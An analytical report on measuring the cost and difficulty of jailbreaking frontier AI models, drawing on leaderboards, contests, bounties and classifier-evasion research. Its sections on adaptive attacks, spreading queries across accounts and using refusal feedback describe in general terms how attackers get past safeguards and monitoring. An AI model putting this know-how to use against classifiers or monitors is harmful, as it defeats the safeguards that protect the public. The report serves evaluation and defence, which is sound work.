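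| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among the expert's 500 | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

The $14,000 figure is a statistical minimum from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The announcement also gives a cost of only $24 for cyberattacks, Grok 4.5's weakest area.

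About one in 16 random attacks was universal for Grok 4.5, and about one in 56 was for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the expert's attacks, about three in four worked on Grok and nearly half on Gemini. Experience therefore raised the success rate about 12-fold on Grok and 26-fold on Gemini, but the expert found no universal jailbreak for the other two models.

A test in which every attack fails can still miss many that would work. FAR.AI's toolkit can produce more than 100 million different attacks. If 1,000 chosen at random all fail, then by the rule of three, probably fewer than 0.3% of the total work, which could still be 300,000 attacks.

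The counts may also be too low because the automated grader missed 23.6% of the successes that human graders recognised. If it missed them evenly, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and not count as universal. Timm and colleagues found similar error rates for the two weaker models, so these errors are unlikely to change the ranking.

A newer version of a model is not always harder to break. Ten of the expert's attacks were universal in biology for Grok 4.3, and none were for Grok 4.5. But the random attacks produced more universal jailbreaks overall for Grok 4.5 than for Grok 4.3.

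### Fifty attempts at 1.4%

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models and runs public contests to break them, measures the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. In the November 2026 results of its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the rates were 2.9% and 6.2%.

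A rate of 1.4% looks low, but an attacker can try again. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 would be

1 − (1 − 0.014)⁵⁰ = 0.51

or about 51%. For Gemini 4 Neon, the same calculation gives 95%.

Real attempts aren't independent, so the true chance could be much lower or higher. The 1.4% is an average over many attacks. If 1.4% of them always work and the rest never do, someone who picks one at random and repeats it 50 times still has only a 1.4% chance of success. The provider may also close the account before the fiftieth attempt.

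Attackers are more likely to succeed when they learn from failed attempts. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that most attacks failed, and that those that adapted over repeated tries accounted for most of the successes. Attackers can also reuse each other's work. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) reports that 15% to 50% of attacks carried over to other models.

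Results from Gray Swan's contest of November 2026 suggest that success is uneven across participants. The 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, an average of nearly 1,300 each, and 2.8% of the messages succeeded. If every message had an independent 2.8% chance of success, anyone who sent 25 would have had an even chance of succeeding at least once. Yet only 1,179 participants had any success, and they averaged 133 successful messages each. Many of the others may have sent only a few messages, so the figures don't show how much of the difference was due to skill.

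The share of contest attempts that succeed is a poor measure of progress. In an earlier challenge, in spring 2025, contestants made 1.8 million attempts, of which 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded (Gray Swan, 2025). The rate in the later contest was 2.8%, but the models, the forbidden tasks and the contestants had all changed.

### Bounties and companies' own tests

Some developers pay outsiders to attack their safeguards. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a test in which outsiders tried to get a Claude model guarded by a prototype classifier system to answer ten forbidden questions. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that people spent over 3,700 hours attacking Anthropic's classifiers and found only one fully successful attack.

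One success is too few to give a reliable rate. If every hour had the same chance of success, the result would be compatible with anything from one success per 660 hours to one per 146,000. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes rewards of up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak of an unreleased system, but the size of the reward doesn't show how much it costs to find one.

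The bounty programme 0DIN tries its collection of known jailbreaks on each new model. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 130 of them worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 count is a minimum, because the testers lost access to the model before they had finished. The decline shows that Anthropic closed many old weaknesses, but it doesn't show how hard it is to find new ones.

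*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how a single reported jailbreak led to the model being suspended for nearly three weeks. Amazon researchers had gotten the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. The US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality. Anthropic then found that weaker models could produce the same results, and it trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time.

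The number of jailbreaks found is therefore a poor measure of the danger. Anthropic has proposed rating each jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. This rating can change over time even for the same model. A jailbreak that revealed the software flaw Log4Shell before anyone knew about it would have been rated severe, but revealing it now would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

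Test results can also be hard to compare because they measure different things. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol is one of the two models that had no universal jailbreaks in FAR.AI's tests. The results can both be right, because an attack can succeed on some requests without being universal. OpenAI also lists its figures as evidence of better refusal training, which is only one layer of the safeguards.

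### Hours, dollars, attempts and queries

A break may take few queries but hours of skilled thought, or a huge number of queries but little money. Someone who types one message a minute sends 420 in seven hours, while FAR.AI's comparison took several hundred thousand prompts. In February 2026, UK AISI reported that knowing only whether each query was blocked was enough to defeat two deployed classifiers. This took about 660,000 queries costing $330 for one and 800,000 costing $210 for the other, on accounts exempt from bans.

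There is no exchange rate between these measures because each leaves out something different.

| Measure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Expert hours | Earlier work by other people, and the time a beginner would need |
| Dollars | The cost of developing the tools, which FAR.AI assumes the attacker already has |
| Success rate per attempt | The skill of whoever chose the attempts, and what they learned along the way |
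| Number of queries | The thought behind each query, and the consequences of getting caught |

Even figures in the same unit can represent different amounts of effort. Gray Swan counts each message in its contest as an attempt, but an attempt in its weapons tests can be a conversation of several messages. An hour of a UK AISI specialist's time also achieves more than an average hour in a bounty programme.

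None of the four measures shows whether the answers would help anyone do harm. FAR.AI checked that answers were specific and relevant, but not that they were accurate. UK AISI warns that a model's compliance with harmful requests may not indicate the actual risk.

### The price of a flagged query

Attackers pay for more than the queries themselves. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that researchers should measure an attack by

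cost = total queries × base cost + flagged queries × penalty

A flagged query can lead to a penalty, such as slower service or a closed account, even if the classifier flagged it by mistake. In six tests of published attacks on an image classifier, between 50% and 84% of the queries had the label that the attack was trying to avoid, so a security system would have flagged them.

Suppose an attacker sends 100,000 queries at $0.001 each, the classifier flags half of them, and the provider closes an account after every ten flags. The queries cost $100, but the attacker also loses 5,000 accounts, which cost $25,000 to replace at $5 each. The provider can therefore slow this attacker much more by making accounts harder to replace than by charging more for queries.

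Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, criticise research that assumes attackers can query a model without limit or detection. They argue that a real model is part of a larger system, and that the probing before an attack is often easy to see. By this argument, a test on accounts exempt from bans measures the classifier but not the whole defence. Such a test is still useful, since closing accounts won't help if an attacker finds a cheap supply of them. Debenedetti and colleagues showed that attackers can reduce how many of their queries are flagged, though often only by making many more queries overall.

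Closing accounts after ten flags can be hard on honest users. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of a programmer's queries, someone who sends 100 queries a day would lose their account about every ten days.

A better rule would close an account only if at least ten of its last 50 queries were flagged. The programmer would practically never meet that condition, while an attacker with half of all queries flagged almost certainly would. But the rule would also close the accounts of people whose legitimate work resembles an attack. If 30% of a security professional's legitimate queries are flagged, any given set of 50 has a 96% chance of closing the account.

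OpenAI uses a milder penalty than closing accounts. Its models refuse a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts it considers higher risk, so an honest user flagged by mistake loses some answers but keeps the account.

### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a *safety margin*. An attacker who gets just past the classifier will usually reach only something in this margin, such as routine security work, and needs to get much further to reach dangerous help. The attacker therefore can't conclude from an unblocked request that the search has succeeded.

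The safety margin also causes safeguards to interrupt honest users. In Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026), Anthropic said that at least 95% of Fable 5 sessions ran without the safeguards passing a request to another model. If the safeguards passed on requests in 5% of sessions and one session in 10,000 were malicious, at least 499 of every 500 affected sessions would be honest. The classifier that Anthropic added after the Amazon report also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

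Better training can ease this trade-off. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor and refused fewer harmless ones. But at launch, OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately wanted, including for people who defend computer systems.

### Giving less feedback

A provider can also reveal less about each decision, for example by using the same refusal for every kind of harmful request. Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments suggest that revealing less detail can slow an attacker, but a uniform refusal still gives the attacker one bit of information, which is whether the system refused the request. Padding oracles also show how easily a decision can leak when a system tries to hide it.

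The provider could hide that bit only with something like implicit rejection, which would also mislead honest users. Anthropic instead tells Fable 5 users when a classifier has blocked a request, and passes the request to the weaker Opus 4.8. But according to *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5 gives degraded answers about building cutting-edge AI.

Auditors need to tell a refusal from a poor answer and to know which model replied. Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that Anthropic had rejected a claimed break of Fable 5, partly because some outputs had come from a different model.

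As a compromise, a company could give ordinary users short refusals and give approved auditors the classifier's decisions and scores. The auditors would then depend on the company for access, and the company would have to keep attackers from obtaining auditor accounts.

### Limiting the number of queries

With a limit of 1,000 queries a day, an attack that needs 100,000 queries would take one account 100 days. An attacker with 100 accounts could finish in a day. A rate limit therefore works only as well as the provider's control over new accounts. Identity checks would make accounts harder to replace, but they would also take some privacy from honest users and exclude people without suitable documents.

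The same limit could prevent a careful audit. At 1,000 queries a day, the 3 million random tests needed to look for a one-in-a-million failure would take more than eight years. An auditor usually isn't willing to break the rules by opening thousands of accounts, as an attacker might.

Businesses that send many legitimate requests have the same problem. A provider can raise the limit for customers it has checked, which helps established companies and laboratories more than new firms or independent researchers.

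### Monitoring across many interactions

A classifier that judges each exchange separately can miss a search whose pattern is obvious across thousands of queries. UK AISI therefore recommends monitoring that combines evidence across interactions. OpenAI has expanded the information its monitoring systems use for high-risk users, to detect misuse that a single conversation might not reveal.

Monitoring requires providers to keep records. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, Anthropic requires all traffic from its newest models to be kept for 30 days. This affects every customer, including hospitals and law firms with confidential material. Forrester also warns that the government could gain visibility into such monitoring.

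Attackers may spread their queries over many accounts. The provider can look for links between accounts, but people in the same office or university may share a network and ask similar questions. If the provider treats them as one attacker, it may block all of them because of one person's behaviour.

An audit looks particularly suspicious because it consists of many systematic attempts to make the model fail. Exempting the auditor from monitoring avoids a ban but leaves the monitoring untested. The provider could instead keep the monitoring on, block it from closing the account, and record when it would have done so. OpenAI ran safeguards in this observation-only mode in one of its own tests of GPT-6 Astra, although it was studying the model's behaviour, not an outside attacker's.

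None of these limits applies to a model whose weights are public. Anyone can run a copy on their own computer, where the developer can't see the queries, count them or close an account. UK AISI adds that users can disable the separate monitoring models and that the developer can't repair copies people have already downloaded.
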